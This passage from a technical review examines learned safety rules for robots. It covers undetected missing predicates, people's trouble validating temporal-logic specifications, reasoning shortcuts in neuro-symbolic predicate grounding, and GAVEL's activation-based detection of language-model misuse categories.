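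The method also produced something close to a false alarm. When participants tried to keep the cup near the table, the robot had the right feature, but its cost function favoured dropping to table height immediately. Most people lowered the arm gradually, so a single demonstration was ambiguous. The robot identified the feature only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

For corrections made during a task, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate of β. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the person's actual push. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, or mostly in another direction, they were probably correcting something else. In tests with another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

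A user study with 12 participants and four tasks then tested whether this improved learning. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. It had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, while the other learned less from pushes it could not explain.

When the robot lacked the feature, the cautious version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and its weights moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious version (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot can recognise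 that a push is about an unknown feature without knowing what that feature is.

Ignoring unexplained input is also a poor default for safety. If the cart discounted every slow approach it could not explain, it would keep the dry-floor limit and discard the only evidence against that limit. Bobu and colleagues suggest a robot could instead stop and ask for clarification, which suits a safety constraint better.

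### A careful driver who looks slightly careless

Suppose that the fast approach to a delivery point takes 10 seconds and the slow one takes 11. The driver always takes the fast approach on dry floors and the slow one on wet floors. If time is the learner's only cost, its model gives the slow approach a probability of

e^(−11β) / (e^(−10β) + e^(−11β)) = 1 / (1 + e^β).

The value of β that fits best is the one that makes this probability equal to the share of slow trips:

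| Share of trips on wet floors | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0 |

If 5% of the trips are on wet floors, the learner models the driver as picking the best approach 95% of the time and making a mistake on the rest, even though the driver never makes one. With a flag threshold of β = 1, the learner would flag a problem only if more than about 27% of the trips were on wet floors. More trips in the same proportions would make the estimate of β more precise but wouldn't move it towards the threshold.

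Calculating β separately for each day would work better. On a day when the whole floor was wet, every approach would be slow and β would fall to zero, while on dry days it would be very high. A driver who made occasional random mistakes would not produce such a sharp division between days. The engineer could then look for what the days with low β had in common.

Bobu and colleagues say that the method's biggest limitation may be that a robot can explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong hypothesis, and so mistake a missing feature for slight noise. The problem gets worse as the hypothesis space grows, because it becomes more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits. Suppose cleaners mop the warehouse every morning and the floor dries by nine. If the cart's vocabulary includes the time of day, the rule "keep to v² ≤ 2d before nine and v² ≤ 4d afterwards" fits every drive.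 The learner would infer that the driver is perfectly consistent and raise no flag, and the cart would be dangerous after an afternoon spill.

Adding predicates can therefore make a missing one harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a rich hypothesis space will need many varied demonstrations to rule out every wrong hypothesis. In this example, one recording of a careful driver after an afternoon spill would be more useful than another hundred morning recordings.

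A low β also does not identify the cause of the problem. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. The cart's driver might be slow because the floor is wet, or because new drivers learn gradually and do not fit the formula.

### Robots that ask about uncertain features

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aims to find out which feature a robot has misunderstood. It assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant if they pay attention to it. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about that distance or may have been concentrating on something else.

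Their program measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulations in which the demonstrator either attends to the feature or ignores it, then picks the most probable set of neglected features. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about features at random.

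Merker and colleagues also tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. Demonstrations that followed a specific question improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed the person its current behaviour. Much of the advantage came from the way the program weighted the demonstrations. When it used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Every question named the correct feature, so this study did not test the detection step.

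The program can ask only about features already on its list. If the list includes speed and distance, the cart's learner might detect that the driver's speed near people varies and ask for demonstrations in which the driver pays attention to speed. If the driver gave them on a dry floor, they would again support the dry-floor limit.

In some of the simulations, the language model GPT-5.2 first shortened the list by removing features that seemed irrelevant. This worked well when the extra features were distances to objects such as an apple and a fork. But the prompt instructed the model to exclude any feature whose importance was unclear. This is the wrong default for a safety constraint, because the filter could remove the predicate that the learner needs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare, and also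 assumes a list of candidate features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that can add features to its initial list, but relies on a person to notice the error. The person watches the robot and types a correction, such as a warning about spilling coffee on a laptop. A language model then judges whether the existing features can account for the correction, and proposes a new feature if they cannot.

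In the user study, 12 participants saw the robot's path next to the correct one, which made errors much easier to spot than they would be in a warehouse. A supervisor who watched the cart only on dry floors would have nothing to correct, and the first visible sign of the missing predicate might be a near miss on a wet floor.

None of these experiments measures how often a learner notices by itself that its vocabulary lacks something important, and neither do Cho and colleagues' tests of the constraint learner ILCL. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls for tests that deliberately omit relevant objects or hide relevant conditions, to measure whether a robot recognises the limits of its description of the world.

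For the cart, such a test could withhold the predicate wet, give the learner drives on both wet and dry floors, and count how often it reports that none of its rules explains the driver's behavior. Repeating the test on the same drives with the predicate restored would show how often the learner raises a false alarm. The experimenters should also vary the share of wet-floor drives, since a learner that detects the gap when half the drives are on wet floors may miss it when only 5% are.

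## Whether people can tell what a learned rule permits

An engineer who reads a learned rule might notice that its vocabulary lacks something important, even when the learner cannot detect this. This is one of the main reasons to learn symbolic rules. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, describe symbolic regression as a way to discover "interpretable mathematical expressions". de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, say that people can inspect, debug and adapt a formula by hand. The usual argument is that a rule is short and its predicates mean something to the reader, whereas a neural network contains many numbers with no obvious meaning. Someone who knows what v and d stand for should be able to predict what (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) permits.

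But "interpretable" can refer to three different abilities:

- **Reading** a rule means restating it correctly: the square of the speed is at most four times the distance.
- **Simulating** a rule means working out what it does in one case. At 3 m/s with a person 2 m ahead, 9 is more than 8, so the rule forbids the state.
- **Validating** a rule means judging whether everything it permits is safe.

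Safety engineers need validation, which is much harder than the other two because it covers every state at once and depends on facts about brakes and floors that are not in the rule.

### A game of capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can validate rules in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for numerical measurements that can put time limits on operators such as "always". They first searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Only three of those cited any social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

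One formula that Siu and colleagues quote from this literature looks like this with words in place of symbols:

```
(A and B) or ((not A) and C)

A = always (z < 1.69), from time 470 to 491
B = always (vy ≥ 3.31), from time 473 to 490
C = eventually (y < 10.54), from time 473 to 491
```

Every part has a definite meaning, but it takes some work to see which trajectories the whole formula permits.

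In the experiment, 62 adults judged specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Most were volunteers from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed the board and a specification for blue's movements. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it.

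The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line, and a decision tree. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

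The mistakes were also dangerous. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer could approve a bad rule for the cart in the same way. The rule (v × v) ≤ (7 × d) permits 2 m/s with a person 3 m ahead, which is safe on a dry floor because the cart needs only 1 m to stop. It also permits 4 m/s with a person 2.3 m ahead, which is unsafe.

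Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence gave almost no warning of mistakes. Those who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. They scored somewhat better, but the correlation between familiarity with formal methods and score was weak (0.28).

Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected participants' accuracy, though they tended to prefer the English version. They tended to make slightly more errors on more complex specifications, and the longest had only 49 symbols, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length.

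Siu and colleagues warn against reading the 45% as a forecast for real workplaces. The participants were new to the task, did not know how often specifications were wrong, and lost nothing by approving a bad one. An engineer who has worked with carts for years might do much better, but a warehouse is more complicated than a board with stationary opponents.

### Misreading "until"

People make fewer mistakes when they only have to read or simulate a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well students on a logic course and 29 researchers understood linear temporal logic, which is widely used. They began the project after a roboticist introducing the logic in a talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

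When participants judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, about 11% of their 728 answers showed a misconception. When they translated formulas into English, students got 23% or 24% wrong, depending on the year, and researchers got 15% wrong. Writing a formula from an English description was harder still. Both groups of students got 47% wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong.

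Many of the reading errors involved "until". For example, (v < 1 until g > 0) requires the cart to pass a gate eventually and to stay below 1 m/s before then. Some people think "P until Q" is also true if Q never happens, so they would believe the cart may wait in front of the gate forever. About half of the students in one year made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 in the next. Others think P must become false when Q becomes true, which would mean that the cart has to speed up at the gate. The learner ILCL returns formulas with several nested uses of "until" and "release", so its users could make the same errors.

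Meaningful predicate names may also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rick Vinter with computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, the participants tended to use everyday reasoning about them instead of following the logic. Someone who reads a rule about a cart and a person may similarly picture the cart moving safely and overlook dangerous movements that the rule also permits.

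### Practice and better notation

Training and better tools might help people judge specifications. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Siu's group, tried a standard teaching method, which is to have people work through examples. In a similar grid game, one group had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. A second group did the same, but a program rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing paths.

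| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, although drawing took much longer. The overall accuracy of 65% is not an improvement on the 45% in the earlier study, because this study had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Participants were not significantly worse at invalid specifications than at valid ones, so the tendency to approve may depend on how the experimenters ask the question. With 55 participants and a single session, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from practice.

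The drawings help explain why examples did so little. Of the paths drawn by people without feedback, 34% broke the specification they were meant to obey. Yet people who approved an invalid specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. Those who approved it had understood its conditions well enough to find safe paths, but had missed the unsafe paths it also allowed.

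A small study by Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, found more benefit from better notation. They divided long formulas into named subtasks, with a top-level formula for how the tasks fit together, such as "do task 1, then task 2", and separate formulas defining each task. Participants chose which of four English descriptions matched a formula. They were right 86.3% of the time with the divided formulas and 65.0% with ordinary ones, and took 47 seconds with the divided formulas compared with 78 for the ordinary ones.

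These figures come from 20 of the 25 people Luo and Liu recruited. They excluded those who scored poorly on the same questions, which probably raised both percentages. The two versions of each formula were also not exactly equivalent, so the divided version may sometimes have described an easier condition. The task tested only reading, so participants did not have to judge whether a formula permitted something dangerous.

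*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic, who used an interface to ask about an agent's behaviour in traffic, could usually match formal queries with English descriptions. However, some did not understand the constraints in a query and mostly chose to ignore them, even though constraints would be the most important parts of a safety rule.

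### Judging cases instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues recommended asking people to choose between several specifications and showing them example behaviour. PICK, a tool designed for people who ask a language model to write a formula, does both (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). It gathers several candidate formulas, finds cases on which they disagree, and asks the user to accept or reject each case. PICK removes a candidate after two votes against it.

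For example, if the candidate rules were (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) and (v × v) ≤ (7 × d), PICK could show a cart moving at 4 m/s with a person 3 m ahead. Only the second rule permits this. An engineer who knows that the cart needs 4 m to stop on a dry floor can reject the case without reading either rule.

Prasad and colleagues tested the tool on regular expressions, patterns that define permitted strings of text, such as valid dates. Three groups of 50 people worked on four problems. One group chose from a list of four expressions or said that none was correct. The other two groups judged cases, one with the list visible and one without it.

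| Problem | List only | Cases and list | Cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging cases helped a great deal on two problems. On times of day, only the group that judged cases without seeing the list of expressions did significantly better than the control group. On variable names, neither group that judged cases did. Among people who judged cases, seeing the expressions made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a formula's text is what makes it interpretable.

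The dates problem is the most relevant to a learner with the wrong vocabulary, because none of its four candidates was correct. Only 26% of people noticed this from the list, while about two thirds of those who judged cases eliminated every candidate. That comparison may overstate how well the tool works, since careless answers can also eliminate every candidate. In early trials, when one vote was enough to remove a candidate, many people eliminated all of them even on problems that had a correct one.

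The approach also works for temporal logic. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices who used PICK matched people trained in the logic. The novices typically needed 13 judgements to choose among nine candidate formulas and eight to choose among three.

A language model could instead explain a formula in plain English. PICK keeps such explanations for users who want them, but Prasad and colleagues caution that they may be unreliable and may contain the same misconceptions the user has. In the capture-the-flag study, even accurate English translations brought no significant improvement. A model could also answer questions or point out a dangerous case. A fair test would have to include unsafe rules and count how many people approve them, because an explanation can make a rule easier to read without making its omissions easier to find.

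### Why a missing predicate is hard to see

In the capture-the-flag study, every specification that allowed blue to lose lacked a condition that would have ruled out the losing plans. Participants overlooked the missing condition more than half the time, even though the board showed where the red players stood. An engineer reviewing a rule with a missing predicate has a harder task, because the relevant fact may not be visible.

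An engineer who reads the rule (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) can restate it, apply it to any case and prove it correct for a dry floor. If the rule had a 7 instead of a 4, the engineer could check that number against the brakes. But the rule has no symbol for water, so reading it would not prompt the engineer to ask whether the floor is wet.

Different learners can also return this same rule. A learner might leave out the predicate wet because it saw only dry-floor data, where wet made no difference, or because its vocabulary didn't include wet. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs the vocabulary and a description of the data as well as the rule.

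Readers may also assume that any variable a rule does not mention stays the same. Some of Greenman and colleagues' participants wrote formulas as if this were true, and a reader with the same habit could assume that the floor stays dry. In logic, however, an unmentioned variable can take any value, so the rule permits 4 m/s with a person 4 m ahead on every kind of floor.

Worked cases have the same problem if they contain only the learner's own variables. An engineer who pictures a dry floor will accept "4 m/s, person 5 m ahead", although the cart would need 8 m to stop on a wet one. A more careful engineer might answer that it depends on the floor. PICK has an "unsure" button, but pressing it doesn't affect which formulas survive. For a safety constraint, "it depends" may be the most useful answer a person can give, and a tool should prompt them to say what it depends on.

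Experts in the subject are most likely to notice an omission. Kahlmeyer and colleagues credit SRBench++, a 2024 benchmark for symbolic regression, with introducing expert ratings of interpretability. De Franca and colleagues describe a 2022 competition in which programs had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. An infectious-disease expert rated the best formula from each program from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, so a low value on any one pulled it down sharply.

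An epidemiologist might well distrust a formula that ignored vaccination, one of the variables the organisers supplied, but would find it harder to notice the absence of a variable the organisers had never collected. The simplicity score also works against caution because it rewards shorter formulas, and leaving out a variable usually makes a formula shorter. One expert's trust shows that a formula looks plausible, but it doesn't show that the expert can predict where the formula fails.

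One of Hurley and colleagues' participants used a more promising method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to lose while obeying the specification. For the cart, this means asking how it could hit somebody without breaking its rule. Possible answers include wet floors, slopes, heavy loads and worn brakes, none of which appear in the formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, are better at this than experts in logic.

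## Whether learned predicates mean what their names say

An engineer who looks for loopholes in a rule usually assumes that its predicates mean what their names suggest. This is easy to check for speed and distance, because the cart measures both. The predicate wet is harder to check if the cart has only a camera, because a neural network then has to classify the floor as wet or not from a picture. The cart's rule for both floors (v² ≤ 2d if wet, v² ≤ 4d if not) is still readable, but nobody can read the network that determines which limit applies.

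Grounding is the link between a predicate's name and what in the data makes the predicate true. A network that identifies wet floors by the yellow signs cleaners put out would ground "wet" badly, because water can spill without a sign. Pictures of spills without signs would expose that mistake, but some other grounding mistakes can't be exposed by any number of pictures.

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns an image into predicates and a logical rule turns the predicates into a result. Designers often train such a system only on labels for the result, such as "safe" or "unsafe", because labelling every predicate in every image is expensive. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the system can then get the results right with predicates that mean the wrong thing, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

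### A knife and a person

Suppose a robot's state is unsafe if it is holding a knife and near a person. One detector is named "holding a knife" and the other "near a person", but training has swapped them, so each responds to what the other should detect:

| Scene | "Holding a knife" | "Near a person" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, person near | true | true | unsafe |
| Knife, nobody near | false | true | safe |
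| No knife, person near | true | false | safe |
| No knife, nobody near | false | false | safe |

The rule still gives the correct result every time with the two detectors swapped, so training only on labels for the rule provides no error signal to correct the swap. Many systems multiply the two detectors' probabilities, and 0.9 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.9.

The swap does no harm while the robot uses only this rule. It causes problems when an engineer reuses a detector in another rule, such as one requiring the robot to move slowly near a person. The "near a person" detector responds to knives, so a robot with an empty gripper would approach people at full speed. A solver could still prove that the robot always slows down when "near a person" is true, but this would only show that the robot slows down for knives.

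*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from driving. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, but its network learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops correctly every time. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance doesn't stop for people in the road.

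### Counting the wrong meanings

The 2023 paper also shows how to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of predicates in a scene, α(g) the combination the detectors report, and β the rule that turns a combination into a result. The detectors fit the labels if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

One mapping α that meets this condition is the correct one, which reports every combination as it is. All the others are shortcuts.

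In the knife example, the detectors must report "knife, person near" correctly, because no other combination gives the result "unsafe". They can report each of the three safe combinations as any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 mappings, 26 of them shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap. In another, the detectors report "no knife, nobody near" for every safe scene, so both respond only when a knife and a person appear together. In general, M combinations with the same result multiply the number of mappings by Mᴹ.

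That count assumes training images of all four scenes. If no image shows a knife with nobody near, the detectors can report that scene as anything, and the number of mappings rises to 36. If the images show only the three safe scenes, as in recordings of careful experts, the number is 108. The detectors may then never report a knife, even when the robot is holding one beside a person. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut, in which a network trained to satisfy "if P then Q" does so by always reporting that P is false.

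The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that the image determines the true predicates, the predicates determine the result, and the network can learn any mapping. It also covers only detectors that give definite answers, but Marconato and colleagues report a later theorem that extends it. If the count of shortcuts is zero and the logical part of the system meets a technical condition, any system that fits the labels perfectly has correctly grounded predicates.

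An engineer can therefore look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the constraints and tests whether exactly one mapping satisfies those constraints. The knife rule fails this test because swapping the two parts joined by "and" doesn't change the result.

### Handwritten digits and dashcam pictures

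Shortcuts also occur in practice. In one of the 2023 experiments, three neuro-symbolic systems learned to add pairs of handwritten digits. The training data included every possible pair but had labels only for the sums. Marconato and colleagues trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 nearly perfect models of it. Depending on the system, 83% to 100% of these models had learned a shortcut. No models learned one when the systems processed each digit separately.

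Separate processing was not enough when the data had gaps. In the next experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A system can exchange the even digits for odd ones and still get all of these sums right. The three systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. (The score, F1, takes account of both missed and false detections.)

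The third experiment used real photos taken from a car's dashboard. The system chose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 predicates such as "road clear". It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the predicates. Also training it on predicate labels raised the predicate score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of these labels were poor, especially for left turns, where annotators had often marked the necessary predicates as absent.

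### What removes shortcuts

The same counting method shows how much each remedy would help with the knife rule, given images of all four scenes:

| Training information | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Labels for the knife rule | 27 |
| The same, plus labels for "move slowly if near a person" | 4 |
| Labels for the knife rule, with a separate input for each detector | 1 |
| Direct labels for both predicates | 1 |

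Labeling the predicates directly is the most obvious remedy, but in the worst case the labels have to cover every combination of predicates, and 21 predicates have 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Another method needs fewer labels. It labels a few typical examples of each predicate and compares new images with them, which works if images of the same thing resemble one another in the network's internal representation. Neither method removed every shortcut in the driving task.

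**Several rules that share predicates** can also rule out many shortcuts. In the knife example, labels for the second rule fix the meaning of "near a person". Three shortcuts remain, all in scenes with nobody near, where the knife detector may be always on, always off or reversed. In the digit experiments, systems scored 0 on the digits when trained only on sums, between 38 and 78 when trained only on products, and at least 98 when trained on both. The choice of second task matters, though. In a similar example, Marconato and colleagues show that a shortcut can remain when the second task asks which digit is larger instead of asking for the product.

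Building known structure into the detectors limits what each one can respond to. An engineer could give the knife detector a picture of the gripper alone and the person detector a picture of the surroundings. The detectors could then no longer swap roles, because neither would receive the other's input. But this needs a reliable way to divide the image, and it doesn't fix gaps in the training data. If no training image showed a person near an empty gripper, a knife detector that always reported a knife would still fit every label.

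It helps that the cart measures speed and distance directly. A label for its rule depends on water only when v² is between 2d and 4d. A network that receives only a picture of the floor can learn from those states what water looks like and apply this everywhere. If it also receives speed and distance, it can be right about water in those states and wrong in all the others. The cart's rule would still work, but another rule that used the predicate wet might not.

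Remedies that need no extra labels are less reliable. One penalizes the network when it reconstructs the image poorly from its predicates, which discourages it from merging different things but does not prevent a swap. In the experiment with 16 pairs, no single remedy worked for all three systems. Some combinations worked well, but one system never scored above 62 on the digits.

Another approach is to identify ambiguous predicates. Marconato and colleagues do this by training five to ten networks to fit the same labels in different ways. For the knife rule, only some of the networks would swap the detectors. All of them would classify a knife with nobody near as safe, but they would differ on which predicate is true. An engineer could then label the predicates in that scene first.

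Good predicates can also get worse when a network is retrained. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a system that learned high-quality predicates for one task and quickly lost them on the next, because a shortcut fitted both tasks. So an engineer who retrains a network for a new rule has to test the old predicates again.

### Learning the rule and the predicates together

So far the rule has been fixed and correct, but a system that learns both its rule and its predicates can be wrong in far more ways. It could learn a single detector that responds only when a knife and a person appear together, along with the rule "unsafe if this detector is true". That rule is shorter than the correct one, so a preference for short rules would favour it. Renaming the detector would not fix the problem, because the detector does not distinguish a knife from an empty gripper when nobody is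 near.

Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts and report that the usual remedies help less against them. Even when direct labels make the predicates accurate, the system may learn the wrong rule.

Rules about time have shortcuts too. In one example from the overview, an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. Either item can come first, so the agent can confuse the two. An analysis of temporal formulas common in reinforcement learning found very large numbers of such shortcuts. They did not harm learning on a single task, but they can make the predicates useless for a new one. A learner like ILCL avoids the problem only because its variables are measured distances, which its designers have already grounded.

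### NEUPRO and the REASON dataset

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) train predicates for robot safety from labels for the rules that use them. Domain experts write the rules, and the system, NEUPRO, learns only the predicates. An existing vision model, Grounding DINO, finds the objects in a photograph. A small network then gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "the robot is holding scissors".

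A differentiable reasoner applies the rules to these values. It multiplies values for "and", subtracts a value from 1 for "not", and takes roughly the largest value for "or". If "scissors are in the gripper" has value 0.9 and "scissors are close to a person" has value 0.8, the rule that joins them with "and" gets 0.72. Every step is a smooth calculation, so training can trace an error in the result back to the predicates that caused it.

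The network evaluates each predicate from features of the objects named in the rule. This should make some swaps harder, since features of a gripper and a knife contain little information about people.

Ye and colleagues also built REASON, a dataset of real robot scenes with labels for predicates, rules and results. Its seven tasks include keeping objects from colliding and not pointing a knife at a person. They compared NEUPRO with ordinary image classifiers, each trained for one task, and with two small vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

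| Method | Accuracy on individual tasks | Accuracy on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| NEUPRO | 92–100% | 92% |
| One classifier per task | 79–98% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 39–80% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 with the rules in its prompt | 39–82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (4B) | 21–53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 with the rules in its prompt | 30–54% | 48% |

The language models were not trained on REASON, and much stronger models exist. High accuracy on the tasks also does not rule out shortcuts, since shortcuts by definition give the right results.

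Testing the predicates directly is more informative. Ye and colleagues tested eight predicates, and NEUPRO was more accurate than both language models on all of them. But they used only five images per predicate, and a detector that is right in 80% of images would get all five right about a third of the time.

The transfer tests are better evidence. Predicates trained on one task stayed accurate on another and also worked for objects that were not in the training data. A swapped detector would probably fail such a test, because the new rule would combine it with different predicates.

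NEUPRO also classified every scene correctly in a test where the safety of a position depended on the object being held. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is safe. Qwen3.5 classified 96% of the scenes with soft objects correctly but none of those with hard objects, so it apparently called almost everything safe. NEUPRO had an advantage because its background knowledge included which objects are hard.

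That background knowledge is part of the vocabulary, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO can miss a violation if a rule or an object's property is missing. It also has no information about an object that Grounding DINO fails to detect. With a rule such as "unsafe if holding a knife and near a person", an undetected knife makes a dangerous scene look safe. NEUPRO works from one still image, so it could not determine the cart's speed.

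### GAVEL's 23 elements

Predicates can also describe what a language model is doing. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) detects 23 such predicates, called cognitive elements, in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to buy something or click on a link. Three are tasks, six are kinds of behaviour (such as threatening someone), and seven are topics (such as taxation).

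For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote hundreds of short examples. The monitored model then had to revise each example while thinking about the element, and a small network learned to recognise the resulting activations. Because each training example is labelled directly with its element, the detectors cannot swap the way the knife detectors did.

Boolean rules combine the elements into nine categories of misuse:

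| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | creating content, and (click or enter, or provide something, or personal information) |
| SQL injection | writing a database query, and incorrect SQL syntax |
| Delusional thinking | conspiratorial, and (emotional, or posing as human, or sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | creating content, and LGBTQ+ topics, and (threats or hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | creating content, and electoral politics |
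| Racism | creating content, and ethnic or racial identity, and (threats or hate speech) |
| Tax scams | threats, and taxation |
| Romance scams | emotional, and (any of the seven instructions, or payment tools), and (building trust, or posing as human) |
| E-commerce scams | personal information, and payment tools, and any of the seven instructions |

An element usually counts as present if it occurs anywhere in the conversation. The rules therefore ignore order, so a threat followed much later by an unrelated question about tax would count as a tax scam. A grammar with time operators could distinguish such a conversation from an actual tax scam.

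Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on conversations in each category and on 500 harmless conversations about related subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on harmful and on harmless conversations. With Mistral-7B as the monitored model, the averages over the nine categories were:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | under 1% |
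| Llama Guard 4 | 93% | 3% |
| Activation classifier for whole categories | 92% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 69% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | 55% | 2% |

Four other methods from research papers scored between 59% and 87%. The general moderation tools were at a disadvantage because their makers did not design them for categories such as tax scams. GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plainly worded violations when Rozenfeld and colleagues told it exactly what to look for. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier than real use.

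The activation classifier is the fairest comparison for GAVEL's choice of vocabulary, because it also reads activations but has one predicate for each whole category. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that broad predicates pick up irrelevant patterns and cause false alarms. But if predicates are too narrow, with a separate one for every variety of hate speech, the rules become unwieldy. The researchers recommend starting from one concrete violation, choosing a few elements that describe it, and writing the rule. This keeps the vocabulary small, but the rules cover only violations that somebody has thought of.

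Some evidence suggests that the elements' meanings match their names. The detectors trained on English examples also caught 86% to 98% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested, so they do not depend on particular English words.

Taken literally, the election rule should flag a model that helps a student write an essay about voting systems, yet it flagged only 2% of the related harmless conversations. Perhaps few of those conversations involved writing anything. Or the detectors may respond to something narrower than "creating content" and "electoral politics", in which case the rule works partly because its predicates don't match their names. GAVEL raised false alarms in 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another.

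### Neurons as ready-made predicates

GAVEL has to train a detector for its elements. If a model's individual neurons already responded to recognisable things, engineers could use them directly as predicates. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons unsuitable for human interpretation because many respond to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so a "cat" predicate based on it would also be true of a car seen from the front.

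Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that these take a lot of compute to train and may not contain the concept that a safety rule needs.

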